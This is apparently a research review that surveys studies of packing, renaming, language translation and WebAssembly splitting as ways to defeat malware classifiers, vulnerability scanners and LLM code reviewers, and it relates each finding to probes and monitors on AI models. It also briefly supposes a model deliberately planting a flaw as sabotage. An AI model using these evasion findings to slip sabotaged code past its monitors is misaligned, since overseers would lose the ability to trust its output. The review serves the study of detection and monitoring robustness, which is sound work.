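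When none of the harmless files were packed, the top feature was usually the four-letter string "QQSV", which represents a sequence of ordinary machine instructions that Microsoft's compiler produces. The string appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked harmless files and in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, where packing had mostly hidden it. Once the mixture included packed harmless files, the classifier relied instead on fragments of the digital certificates with which publishers sign their software. In one run with mostly packed harmless files, such a fragment appeared in 67% of the packed harmless files and 4% of the malware. Certificates and text fragments still dominated when every file was packed. The researchers counted 85% to 90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour.

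A missing certificate is a reasonable ground for suspicion and a better clue than packing. But a certificate shows who published a program, not what the program does, and Aghakhani and colleagues note that valid signatures helped the malware Stuxnet and Flame get past antivirus products. The results also depend on how closely the small tree matches the classifier. On a different dataset, EMBER, Mohammed and Zhang found that a single feature sometimes received all the importance. In one run, that feature was whether the program imports a particular Windows function used for drawing on the screen. A classifier with over 95% accuracy can hardly have relied on that alone, so the tree probably left out much of what the classifier used. Mohammed and Zhang's main finding is more secure, because a second type of classifier showed the same pattern on the wild set.

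Classifiers that work on images of files have also had trouble with packing. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, Vinod and Conti (2025) trained a network to assign malware to one of 15 families. Its F1 score was 87.8% on ordinary test files and 35.7% on files packed with UPX. Adding packed copies of existing samples to the training set raised the score on packed files to 51.1% and barely changed the score on ordinary files. The original network was much more robust to a milder obfuscation that replaces individual instructions with equivalent ones, which lowered its score only to 84.7%.

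The size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers could pack only about a quarter of their samples and had no packed samples for four of the 15 families. Naming a family is also harder than deciding whether a file is malicious. A network can lose the details that distinguish two families and still have enough information to recognise both as malware.

*Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its network classifies programs using the list of Windows functions they import. It was tested on 106 malicious programs packed with UPX, each scored before and after unpacking. Recall was 97.16% on the unpacked versions and 92.08% on the packed ones, a difference of about five programs. Pairing is a good design because only the packing differs between the two versions of each program.

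Still, the high recall on packed files is odd because, as the researchers point out, a packed file reveals mainly the functions that the stub needs. They suggest that the stub itself carries some signal. If so, the network may have recognised UPX rather than the malware inside. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because the pairs contained no harmless programs. Packing 106 harmless programs with UPX and counting the false alarms would have largely settled the question.

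### The same risk in training a probe

A probe can make the same mistake. If most of the obfuscated code in its training set is malicious and most of the harmless code is plain, weights that respond to obfuscation will separate the two groups well. A test set with the same imbalance would give a high AUROC and hide the problem. The probe might flag a commercial product that its developer packed before release, or ordinary web code, which companies often obfuscate. It might also miss malicious code in a style that appeared only in harmless training examples. Misleading training labels had a similar effect on some of Jiang and colleagues' probes for cheating.

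A classifier does not necessarily use the most robust information available to it. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on wild files and tested it on files packed with Petite, its false positive rate was 74.85%. Petite preserves the Rich header, and a classifier trained on that header alone had a false positive rate of 8.44% on the same files. The first classifier also had access to the header, but it relied on other features that separated its training files better and stopped working when the packer changed. A language model that understands a program may represent the program's purpose in its activations, which would give a probe better information than file size or byte sequences. The probe could still rely on signs of obfuscation instead if they separated its training examples more cleanly.

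The malware studies suggest how to check whether a probe has learned to recognise obfuscation tools rather than malicious code. A developer can obfuscate harmless and malicious training examples with the same tools, keep some tools back for testing, and report false positive rates on obfuscated harmless code separately. Swapping the packers used for harmless and malicious programs would also work as a test for probes. The developer would train the probe on harmless code obfuscated with one set of tools and malicious code obfuscated with another, then test it with the sets swapped. If its accuracy falls far below chance, it has learned to recognise the tools.

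## Tests on renamed and restructured code

Packing hides almost the whole program from a static detector. Renaming and restructuring hide much less, because all the code is still in the file and a patient reader could work out what it does. These milder changes have still defeated many detectors. Most of the measurements come from Android apps and JavaScript.

### Android antivirus products

In *DroidChameleon*, Rastogi, Chen and Jiang (2013) took six known malicious apps that ten commercial antivirus products all detected. They altered each app until each product stopped detecting it, and succeeded for all 60 combinations of app and product. In 10 of these, rebuilding the app without changing any of its instructions was enough, and none took more than two kinds of change. None required encrypting the app's instructions, which would have hidden them from static analysis.

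The changes that worked also showed what the products' signatures matched. At least 43% of the signatures relied on file names, checksums and similar details, not on the code. About 90% needed no analysis of the app's instructions, because a signature can directly match names and strings stored in the file as plain text. Such a signature fails when the text changes. Only one product analysed the instructions. It compared which functions each part of the app called, and renaming was not among the changes that defeated it.

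Six samples are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the study included no harmless apps. Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations on Android*, altered 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless apps, which gave them 73,362 new versions. For the 21 most popular products, the average F1 score fell from 87% on the originals to 67% on the altered apps. It varied with the type of change:

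| Change to the app | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| New signing certificate only | 85% |
| Reordered functions and variables | 76% |
| Altered control flow | 68% |
| Renamed functions and variables | 67% |
| Added junk code | 66% |
| Indirect function calls | 64% |
| Encrypted strings | 63% |
| Renamed classes | 61% |
| Edited manifest | 60% |

Edits to the manifest produced the lowest score, with one product falling from 94% to 21%. The manifest is a configuration file that lists an app's components and permissions and contains no program code. Indirect calls had a mixed effect. Four products did better on apps that used them, probably because they treat such calls as a warning sign, but another wrongly flagged 307 harmless apps.

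The rows are only roughly comparable because the tools failed on many apps, so each row covers a different set. Many altered apps also stopped working. In a sample of 1,750, only 1,069 installed and ran the same components as the original, and one tool that encrypted strings left out the function for decrypting them. Missing a malicious app that crashes is a minor error, so part of the measured loss would not matter to users.

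Combining several changes to the code made no difference on average: the F1 score was 61% for both single and combined changes. *On the evaluation of android malware detectors against code-obfuscation techniques* (Nawaz et al., 2022) found that mixing different kinds of changes did have an effect. Seven of the ten products tested had a best detection rate of almost 100% against individual changes, but none reached 100% against the mixtures.

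### Learned detectors for JavaScript

A learned classifier might be more robust than a signature, because it weighs many features and doesn't depend on any single string. Ren, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation on Static Machine Learning-based*, tested four published detectors. They trained each one on 20,000 collected scripts, half of them malicious, and tested it on 5,000 others before and after six kinds of change:

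- control-flow flattening, which breaks a program into pieces and lets a central loop choose the next one
- data obfuscation, which disguises names and strings
- dead code injection, which adds useless code
- debugging protection, which interferes with tools for inspecting a running program
- self-defending code, which stops working if someone reformats it
- minification, which shortens names and removes spaces, mostly to make pages load faster

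They also tried three pre-trained models of code: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. Each cell in this table gives the false negative rate followed by the false positive rate. The last two columns are averages over the six changes.

| Detector | What the classifier reads | Original scripts | Altered scripts | Altered scripts, after retraining on the same change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | Sequences of tokens | 0.3% / 13.5% | 1.9% / 80.4% | 13.7% / 9.8% |
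| ZOZZLE | Features of the syntax tree | 0.6% / 0.6% | 10.0% / 0.6% | 0.6% / 0.3% |
| JAST | Sequences of syntax elements | 0.2% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 21.5% | 0.3% / 0.8% |
| JSTAP | Syntax elements linked by control and data flow | 0.5% / 0% | 22.3% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 1.0% |
| CodeBERT | The model's representation of the script | 0.3% / 0.3% | 2.3% / 77.5% | not tested |
| GraphCodeBERT | The model's representation of the script | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.8% / 75.9% | not tested |
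| UniXcoder | The model's representation of the script | 0.1% / 0.4% | 2.5% / 69.4% | not tested |

The same changes caused different kinds of errors in the four published detectors. CUJO and JAST mostly raised false alarms, while ZOZZLE and JSTAP mostly missed malware. JSTAP missed the most, even though it follows how data and control move through a program and so might be expected to withstand renaming. Its classifier looks for short sequences of syntax elements that are more common in one class than in the other, rather than using that analysis to work out what a script does. Obfuscation changes which sequences appear. When the researchers retrained JSTAP on scripts with disguised data, its ten most important features were all new.

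Minification barely affected the false positive rates of these four detectors, but it raised all their false negative rates, up to 29.4% for JSTAP. The detectors had probably learned to associate minification with harmless code, because many of the harmless training scripts came from popular websites, where minification is common. They may have associated other changes with malicious code, since some of the malicious training scripts had probably been obfuscated already. When Ren and colleagues deliberately obfuscated only the malicious training scripts, the detectors flagged 80% to 86% of obfuscated harmless scripts, much like the classifiers that had learned to recognise packers.

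The classifiers built on the three pre-trained models are the closest comparison here to a probe on a reviewer model. Ren and colleagues trained a random forest on each model's representations of the scripts, without changing the model itself. These classifiers were almost perfect on the original scripts, but they flagged 69% to 78% of the harmless altered scripts.

This is a bad sign for probes, but I would not put too much weight on it. The models date from 2020 to 2022 and are tiny by current standards, so they probably understood much less of an obfuscated script than a current model would.

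The classifiers still caught about 98% of the malware. Obfuscation may therefore have raised all the scores without changing their order much, in which case a higher threshold would have removed many of the false alarms. An AUROC would help settle this, but the study reports only error rates at one threshold.

Retraining on altered scripts almost completely restored the performance of three of the four published detectors when the test scripts had undergone the same change. When the test scripts had undergone a different change, error rates were about the same as without retraining. However, each detector was retrained on only one kind of change, which makes the test harder than it would be after training on a mixture. The Windows classifiers that Aghakhani and colleagues trained on mixtures worked on most of the packers left out of training.

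Ren and colleagues also submitted scripts to VirusTotal. Eight of the more accurate engines missed 0.8% of the malicious scripts in their original form, 34% after minification and 40% to 51% after the other changes. False alarms remained rare, except that four engines flagged more than 13% of the harmless self-defending scripts. The engines in the Windows tests had mostly made the opposite error, flagging harmless packed programs.

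### Scanners that look for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability scanner looks for flaws in programs that are usually honest. Pagano, Pisu and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscating Code Vulnerabilities against Static Analysis in JavaScript Code*, measured how many of a scanner's findings disappear when someone obfuscates the code. They define Vulnerability Detection Loss (VDL) as

VDL = 100% × (original findings that disappear) / (all original findings)

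If a scanner reports ten flaws in the original code and only two of them after obfuscation, the VDL is 80%. The measure excludes flaws that the scanner missed in the original code, so a scanner that finds one flaw out of a hundred and still reports it after obfuscation has a VDL of 0%.

The study covers two open-source scanners. Njsscan matches rules against a program's syntax, and Bearer traces where sensitive data goes. A syntax rule might match a call to a database function that receives text straight from a web request. If obfuscation replaces the function's name with a lookup in a table, the rule no longer matches, although the program still makes the same call when it runs.

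Pagano and colleagues first used 16 deliberately vulnerable applications, applying changes both singly and in combination. Before obfuscation, Njsscan found nothing in six of the applications and Bearer found nothing in four. Njsscan's median VDL was 100% on seven of the other ten. Bearer's was about 0% on three applications and 100% on another three, and it mostly lost between 75% and 90% of its findings on the rest.

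The results were similar on 260 real projects from GitHub. Each of eight changes, applied alone, produced a median VDL of 100% for Njsscan's most serious category of findings and at or near 100% for Bearer's high and critical findings. Bearer lost fewer of its medium-severity findings, with a median VDL of about 75% under control-flow flattening and 30% under dead code injection. Across all severities, a single change typically hid about 80% of Njsscan's findings and 85% of Bearer's. Five changes together hid about 93% of Njsscan's and 88% of Bearer's, and adding more made little difference.

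One of the eight changes only removes spaces and line breaks, which should not affect a rule that matches syntax. The near-total loss of detections after this change therefore suggests another cause. The scanners may have failed on files with one very long line, or the obfuscation tool may have made other changes too. Pagano and colleagues mention empty or failed reports on some projects but did not quantify the problem. They conclude that current JavaScript scanners are not robust, but they tested only two and left out more powerful analysers such as CodeQL, which is too little evidence for so general a claim.

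Missing a known vulnerability after obfuscation is often less serious than missing malware. A company can scan its own code before obfuscating it, as Pagano and colleagues recommend. Some of the findings lost in the 260 projects may also have been false alarms, since the researchers had no confirmed list of flaws for them. With malware, the defender usually has only the disguised version. Sabotage can combine the two problems, because a flaw that a model deliberately plants looks like an ordinary vulnerability in a scan, and whoever receives the code may never see a plain version.

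### Undoing the disguise

Another option is to reverse the obfuscation before checking the code. *JSHint* describes a system that evaluates parts of a script to recover the browser functions the script uses, which common obfuscation tools hide. Pagano and colleagues recommend such a step but did not test whether it recovers the lost findings.

Running the code can also help. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) tested a detector of fingerprinting scripts, which recognise visitors by their browsers' characteristics, on 21,617 scripts and four obfuscation tools. Static analysis failed on the output of two tools. The full detector also analyses how scripts behave when they run, and flags a script if either analysis does. Its accuracy stayed above 99%. Both analyses need to have few false alarms, as they did here, because the full detector raises the false alarms of each. Like a sandbox, it would probably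 work less well on malware that waits for a trigger.

### Obfuscation in ordinary web code

Flagging all obfuscated code would not require understanding it, but the amount of code flagged would depend on what counts as obfuscation. In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues examined 46,238 scripts from the 10,000 most popular websites in September 2020. They found at least one transformed script on 89.4% of the sites. Pagano and colleagues cite this as the share of sites that use obfuscation, but nearly all of the transformation was minification. Moog and colleagues' classifier labelled 68.20% of the scripts as minified and only 0.40% as obfuscated, meaning changed in order to hinder analysis. *Hiding in Plain Site* defines obfuscation more broadly, as any use of browser functions that static analysis of the script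 cannot account for. By that definition, 95% of the 100,000 most popular domains use obfuscation, according to Pagano and colleagues.

A detector that flagged every transformed script would flag about 69% of the scripts on popular sites. It would flag between 29% and 73% of the malicious scripts in Moog and colleagues' three collections, and in two of the three it would flag a smaller share than on popular sites. Flagging only obfuscation in the narrow sense would lower the false positive rate to about 0.4%. But if 1 script in 10,000 is malicious, that rate would still produce about 40 false alarms for each malicious script, even if every malicious script were obfuscated.

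Many malicious scripts are not heavily disguised. Moog and colleagues inspected 100 that their classifier had labelled as ordinary code, and found that 25 were ordinary in form and 57 had only renamed identifiers. These proportions may be different now, because the scripts date from 2015 to 2017 and *OBsmith* (2025) notes that web code and the common obfuscation tools have changed considerably since the early measurements.

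## Evidence on translated code and unusual programming languages

Renaming and restructuring keep a program in its original language. If it is translated into another, a detector may have few examples in the new language or may be unable to read the code at all. Malware authors also write in unusual languages from the start, or rewrite existing malware in them. *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues, 2025) lists three ransomware programs that changed language: Akira and Hive moved to Rust, and BlackByte moved from C# to Go.

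### Detection rates for real malware

The same researchers looked up 399,043 malicious Windows programs from Malware Bazaar, a public malware database, on VirusTotal. They recorded what share of antivirus engines flagged each program and, where VirusTotal had this information, its programming language and compiler. Detection rates varied widely by language and compiler, especially among the less common ones, and the differences persisted in the most recent scans.

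Rare compilers lowered detection rates more than rare languages such as Rust and Nim did, even though antivirus companies have few samples in those languages from which to write rules. Even malware in a well-known language had a low detection rate when its author had used an uncommon compiler, such as Pelles C or Tiny C. Apostolopoulos and colleagues plot the rates without giving the numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

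Rare languages may matter less because their compilers often share parts with common ones. Rust's compiler generates machine code with LLVM, which some widely used C and C++ compilers also use, and Nim programs usually pass through an ordinary C compiler. An uncommon C compiler may lay out a program differently, and some analysis tools depend on the usual layout. *Padding Matters* (2025) tested tools that find where each function in a program begins. Some relied heavily on the filler bytes that standard compilers put between functions. If a tool misses a function, later analysis may never examine it.

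However, the field data cannot establish that the compiler itself lowers the detection rate, because malware families differ both in the languages they are usually written in and in how easy they are to detect. Suppose 90% of engines flag family A and 40% flag family B, whatever the language. If the C++ samples are 90% A and 10% B, and the Rust samples are 10% A and 90% B, the average detection rate will be 85% for C++ and 45% for Rust, even though the language makes no difference.

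Malware families and programming languages can be correlated for reasons unrelated to detection. Patsakis (2025) gives two in *Adversarial bypasses on detection engines, from code to binaries*: a group recruits a new malware author, or it changes its code after someone releases a tool that decrypts its victims' files. In both cases much of the code is probably new, so old signatures might have missed it in any language.

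A few prolific malware families can also dominate an average. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) started with 57,293 malicious Windows programs and kept one from each group with identical executable code, which left 11,562. Another bias probably works in the opposite direction, because a file usually enters a malware database only after someone has recognised it as malicious. Malware that every engine misses is therefore probably underrepresented, and if rare compilers help malware escape notice, the field data would understate the effect.

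A classifier can also learn to recognise compilers, much as Aghakhani and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise packers. In a pilot, Basciano and colleagues found that the name of the toolchain (the compiler and related tools) separated their malicious files from their harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. The year of compilation alone reached 0.83. As precautions, they removed both from the descriptions they gave their models and scored programs in .NET, Visual Basic and AutoIt separately.

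### The same program from 50 compilers

Apostolopoulos and colleagues wrote the same two simple malicious programs in 39 languages and built them with 50 compilers or packagers (tools that bundle a script with everything it needs to run). One program ran a well-known command that gives an attacker remote access. The other loaded shellcode, a short piece of ready-made machine code. The researchers chose payloads that antivirus engines normally flag at once and did not disguise them.

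Thirteen of the 50 versions of the command program went undetected, and fewer than five engines flagged another 19. The overall detection rate was 6% for the command program and 21.7% for the shellcode program, but two versions of the shellcode program also went undetected and 11 more had very low detection rates.

The compiler made a large difference to detection even within one language. Depending on the compiler, between 21 of 70 and 51 of 73 engines flagged the shellcode program in C. But uncommon compilers did not always lower detection. Tiny C, which stood out in the field data, produced the second most detected of the 50 shellcode versions, flagged by 45 of 72 engines, while only 5 of 70 flagged its version of the command program. The effect of a compiler therefore depends on the program, and the field result for Tiny C may partly reflect which malware people build with it.

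The test included no harmless programs from the same compilers, so an alarm could be a response to the payload or just to an unfamiliar kind of file. Apostolopoulos and colleagues classed many of the alarms as false positives because the labels were generic or plainly wrong. One engine, for example, labelled a program as Python malware although it was not written in Python. The low detection rates may therefore overstate how often the engines recognised the payload. The test also used only one file for each combination of payload and compiler, so small differences mean little.

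Huang and Lai (2025) ran a similar test in *Legacy Code, Live Risk*, using equivalent programs in C, C#, Fortran and COBOL that all carried the same test payload. They also report significant gaps in detection.

### Runtime code around a small program

Many compilers add standard runtime code to every program, for example to manage memory, and this code can be far larger than the program itself. The shellcode versions all did the same job, but they contained from 6 to 81,793 functions. In one C version, five instructions separated requesting memory from copying the shellcode into it. The Haskell version executed more than 100,000 instructions between those steps.

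Compilers also store data in different ways. The researchers could not confidently locate the shellcode's bytes in 13 of the 50 files. Of those 13, 11 were flagged by five or fewer engines, compared with 8 of the other 37. A signature that matches a fixed run of bytes will fail if the compiler has scattered or re-encoded them.

Scattered data and large runtimes often occur together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The paper's discussion links large runtimes to higher detection rates, but in its own results, four of the five languages it names triggered at most five alarms per shellcode version.

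More training data would partly solve this problem. Harmless and malicious programs from the same compiler contain much the same runtime code, so a classifier trained on many of both could learn to ignore it. More data would help less if the classifier's input leaves out the relevant part of the program. Basciano and colleagues' models read at most 16 functions per program, after a decompiler has turned the machine code back into approximate source code. For a program with 80,000 functions, the result depends heavily on which 16 are selected. The selection relies partly on capa, an open-source tool that searches programs for known capabilities. In Apostolopoulos and colleagues' test, capa mostly failed on the same shellcode files as the antivirus engines.

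A probe on a reviewer model would have a similar problem if it averaged its scores over a long decompiled program. Taking the maximum score instead would risk more false alarms. But runtime code does not affect a monitor on the writer model, because a model that writes a Haskell program produces only the source code, and the compiler adds the runtime afterwards.

### Malware split between JavaScript and WebAssembly

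Besides JavaScript, browsers run WebAssembly, a compact low-level format intended mainly for fast computation. *Wobfuscator* (Romano, Lehmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that translates selected parts of a JavaScript program into WebAssembly, but not the whole program, because WebAssembly lacks many of JavaScript's features. They evaluated it with 43,499 malicious and 149,677 harmless files, most of which they used to train the detectors. The four detectors were the same ones that Ren and colleagues later tested on obfuscated JavaScript, with JSTAP in two configurations.

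| Detector | Recall on original malware | Recall after partial translation |
|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 98% | 18% |
| ZOZZLE | 66% | 63% |
| JAST | 99% | 22% |
| JSTAP, using sequences of syntax elements | 99% | 0% (1 of 4,235 files) |
| JSTAP, using syntax elements with their names and values | 98% | 18% |

ZOZZLE's recall fell little after translation, but the detector had already missed a third of the original malware. The figure for CUJO is less certain than the others because Romano and colleagues left out files that a detector could not parse, and CUJO could parse only 2,255 translated files, compared with 5,649 originals. Its recall in practice would depend on whether the operator blocks unreadable scripts or lets them through. The translation seems reliable, since six popular JavaScript libraries still passed all 2,017 of their tests after being translated.

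Some detectors also failed on obfuscated code that stayed in JavaScript, so translation doesn't explain the whole loss. Romano and colleagues tried four JavaScript obfuscation tools. One lowered JAST's recall to practically zero, and two did the same to JSTAP when it used sequences. But CUJO's recall stayed at 77% or above with all four tools, so translation affected it in a way that ordinary obfuscation did not.

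Xia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Static Semantics Reconstruction for Enhancing JavaScript-WebAssembly Multilingual Malware Detection*, used the same technique to test commercial products. They translated 21,191 malicious scripts and counted a script as detected if at least two engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The detection rate fell from 99.9% to 47.6%, and the average number of engines flagging each script fell from 22.4 to 3.3.

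They then built JWBinder, a tool that reconstructs what the two parts do together. It traces where the JavaScript and WebAssembly parts call each other, rewrites the WebAssembly as roughly equivalent JavaScript, and inserts the result at those points. Unmodified antivirus engines can then check the program as ordinary JavaScript. On 10,000 of the translated scripts, JWBinder raised detection from 49.1% to 86.2%. It caused false alarms on 5 of 1,000 harmless translated programs, all of which VirusTotal had previously passed.

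Most of the improvement came from recovering stored data, such as text. Recovering only this data raised detection to 81.0%, while recovering only the instructions raised it to 64.7%. Many engines were probably matching text or byte patterns, as the Android products in Rastogi and colleagues' study did. On average, 8.3 engines flagged a reconstructed script, compared with 22.4 for an original, so the recovery was incomplete. JWBinder cannot reconstruct code or data that the program creates only while it runs, and extra obfuscation of the JavaScript part could interfere with the tracing.

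More training data would not fix this kind of failure, because a detector that receives only the JavaScript part cannot learn what the WebAssembly part does. With enough translated malware in its training set, it might learn to treat loading WebAssembly as suspicious. But legitimate sites also load WebAssembly, so this shortcut would be much like treating every packed file as malware.

Checking the WebAssembly alone may not be enough either. Xia and colleagues extracted 10,000 WebAssembly files from the translated malware and ran an existing WebAssembly detector on them. It flagged none, but this was a hard test because the detector was designed mainly to find cryptocurrency miners. A more general difficulty is that WebAssembly can reach the browser's functions only by importing them from JavaScript, so an analyst without the JavaScript part may not know which functions the code calls.

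*AndroWasm* (Soi, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on Android, where static analysis tools often do not inspect WebAssembly inside apps. A language model can take an app's WebAssembly and the rest of its code as input together, and researchers have tested how well such models handle mixed-language code.

### Too few examples to learn from

Some programming languages have far more malware samples than others. *MASCOT* (2025) describes a collection of source code for 6,032 malicious Windows programs in 32 languages. Of these, 1,765 are in Python and 1,568 in C++, but only 185 are in Go and 124 in Rust. A classifier trained on only 124 examples could easily learn the quirks of a few malware families and miss new ones. Adding more examples would fix this if they were varied.

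Kim, Oh and colleagues show in *When Does Wasm Malware Detection Fail?* that a classifier trained on a large dataset can still be fragile. They trained MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks designed for Windows programs, on 12,018 WebAssembly files. On 3,006 test files, the networks reached accuracies of 99.87% and 99.93%. They then made 48,840 altered versions of 74 malicious programs, using 22 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour. They tested six detectors, the two networks and four built specifically for WebAssembly. Each was tested on either 43 or 31 of the original programs and their altered versions.

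All six detectors failed on some of the altered programs. Inserting instructions that didn't affect the result got every program past AvastNet and two of the specialised detectors. One of those two, WasmGuard, had been trained on deliberately altered files. It withstood changes to the non-code parts of a program, which its training had covered, but not the inserted instructions. Ren and colleagues' retrained JavaScript detectors had a similar weakness.

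However, the training set was less varied than its size suggests, because its creators had produced it by mutating a small set of programs. Kim and colleagues examined 1,503 samples from its evaluation set and identified only 31 original malicious programs among them. The near-perfect accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how similar the training and test files were, and a classifier trained on thousands of unrelated programs might be more robust.

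Many of the changes were also large. AvastNet typically failed only once the inserted instructions equaled 40% to 78% of the original number. Kim and colleagues did not alter any harmless files, so the study does not measure false alarms. They also warn that hidden correlations in their data, such as those from shared compilers, may have affected the results.

A detector that looks for patterns of behaviour may need fewer examples in each language. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) applied patterns learned from malicious Python packages, unchanged, to 1,762 JavaScript packages, 809 of them malicious. OSSGadget, a tool that matches text in the code, was 44.27% less accurate on the same packages. *MalTotal* (2026) reports an F1 score above 85% for its detector in each of five languages, while the performance of the tools it was compared with varied greatly between languages. Both studies covered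 packages in widely used languages, where a detector can read the source code, so their results may not carry over to rare languages or compiled programs.

Scarce data can weaken a probe in two ways. The language model may have been trained on so little code in a programming language that it represents programs in that language poorly, which only a better model would fix. Or the model may represent the language well, but the probe's training set may contain few labelled examples in it, which a developer can fix more easily by collecting or generating examples. Either problem could affect a monitor on the writer model as well as one on a reviewer model, because the writer's activations depend on the language it is writing in. Some published probes have failed to transfer even to C and C++, which are widely used.

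## Language models as reviewers of obfuscated code

Obfuscation leaves what code does unchanged, and a large language model can in principle follow that, unlike a detector that matches patterns in text or bytes. Early models did this badly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), the source of Wiryadi's figure of 17% to 26% for flipped answers, found that even extra spaces or line breaks could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Renaming a variable to "buffer" led to a false report of a buffer overflow, and models were more likely to judge code safe if a function's name suggested it was.

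Models have become much better since then, but they still miss many flaws in obfuscated code. Nearly all the evidence concerns unintended vulnerabilities, so it applies less directly to malware and sabotage.

### Nineteen transformations and 15 models

In December 2025, Li and colleagues ran the broadest test. They collected 565 files with known vulnerabilities: 128 in Solidity (a language for programs that run on a blockchain), 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 210 in Python. GPT-4o rewrote the files using the 19 techniques in the researchers' scheme, combined into 12 groups. Fifteen models then looked for vulnerabilities in the original and rewritten files. The models whose sizes are public had between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model.

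Each answer received a score from 1 to 4:

- 1: the model reports no vulnerability
- 2: the model reports vulnerabilities, but not the right one
- 3: the model reports the right one and nothing else
- 4: the model reports the right one along with others

Scores of 3 and 4 count as successes. A "downgrade" is a success that becomes a failure after obfuscation, and an "upgrade" is the reverse. False alarms don't lower the score, so a model that lists ten vulnerabilities gets a 4 if one of them is right.

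The success rates of DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model in the study, show how much the effect depends on the technique and the language:

| Version of the code | Solidity | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 29% | 24% |
| Meaningless names | 75% | 24% | 18% |
| Comments removed | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Assembly code mixed in | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Calls to code in another language | 80% | 16% | 7% |
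| Virtualization | 74% | 5% | 5% |

Virtualization, which relies on a purpose-built interpreter, was the most effective attack. Li and colleagues report success rates of up to about 80% for virtualization on C and C++, and about 75% for mixing languages. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell only slightly on Solidity, perhaps because those files average only 35 lines, compared with 256 for the C files.

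The 80% figure may be too high, because virtualizing a long C file is difficult and GPT-4o may have dropped or changed some of the code. If GPT-4o removed a vulnerability, a reviewer that no longer reported it would be right, but the study would count this as a failure.

Across all models and techniques, downgrades made up 10.7% of the Solidity cases, 9.2% of the C++ cases, 8.4% of the C cases and 7.5% of the Python cases. Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity is the most sensitive to obfuscation. But the models had originally found about 58% of the Solidity vulnerabilities and only 15% to 19% of those in the other languages, so they had far fewer detections to lose in those languages. Obfuscation hid about 18% of the vulnerabilities that models had originally found in Solidity and roughly half of those in each of the other three languages, which makes Solidity the least sensitive by this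 measure.

Upgrades occurred in 6.4% to 8.1% of cases, almost as often as downgrades. Li and colleagues suggest that some transformations remove misleading cues. For example, a comment might wrongly state that the program has already checked an input, and a model that can't see the comment has to look at the code. This fits DeepSeek-R1's improvement on C files without comments. Chance probably explains some of the upgrades too. A model that finds only 15% of the vulnerabilities will sometimes get a file right on a second attempt after getting it wrong on the first, regardless of the transformation.

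Li and colleagues also tried a looser criterion that counted any reported vulnerability as a success. Under this criterion, obfuscation rarely lowered success rates and often seemed to raise them. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters went from 39% to 80% on C files after renaming. The researchers infer that models can still detect that obfuscated code is vulnerable but struggle to identify the flaw. However, every file in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged all unreadable code would have scored 100%. The small pre-trained models in Ren and colleagues' JavaScript study flagged most obfuscated scripts, including harmless ones, and the models Li and colleagues tested may have done the same.

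The results on model size are less clear. The paper mainly reports that models below 8 billion parameters were the least stable and that size made little difference above that, but one of its summary findings is that larger models were less stable. Reasoning models in the Qwen and Llama families were more likely to lose a detection than their ordinary counterparts. These reasoning models were ordinary models retrained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models.

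The researchers also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex, on 20 files where obfuscation had caused the most downgrades in other models. The agents lost few detections. The main exceptions were assembly code in Solidity files and virtualization in C and C++ files. This choice of files favours the agents in a comparison with the other models.

### Agents from late 2026

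*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, running them as agents that could search a program's files, run code and try out an attack. The test used 40 real JavaScript applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known vulnerability. All the vulnerabilities became public after the models' release, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

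The researchers obfuscated the applications with a standard tool and, separately, with a new method designed to mislead agents. The table gives each agent's recall, averaged over three runs.

| Agent and model | Original | Standard obfuscation | Method designed against agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 100% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| OpenAnt with GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
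| ZCode with GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs, but after standard obfuscation it did hardly better than the others. Its total cost rose from $34 to $89, and the share of its reports that were correct fell from 78% to 59%. But Codex made fewer false reports on the obfuscated programs, and the share of its reports that were correct rose from 82% to 93%.

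The standard tool broke three of the 40 known exploits, and the programs it obfuscated failed about 12% of their own tests. This damage explains only a small part of the drop in detection. Even if all three of those vulnerabilities had disappeared, Claude Code would have found only about 57% of the remaining 37. All 40 exploits still worked on programs obfuscated with the method designed against agents.

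Agents can also miss vulnerabilities in code that nobody has tried to obfuscate. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on successive versions of the same open-source programs. The versions contained the same vulnerability, yet the agent often found it in one version and missed it in the next. In one case, the developers had only reorganised code, which put two related function calls in separate files. This resembles the flipped answers of 2023, though on a much harder task. Some of the changes may be chance, since the agent did not succeed on every attempt even when the program was the same.

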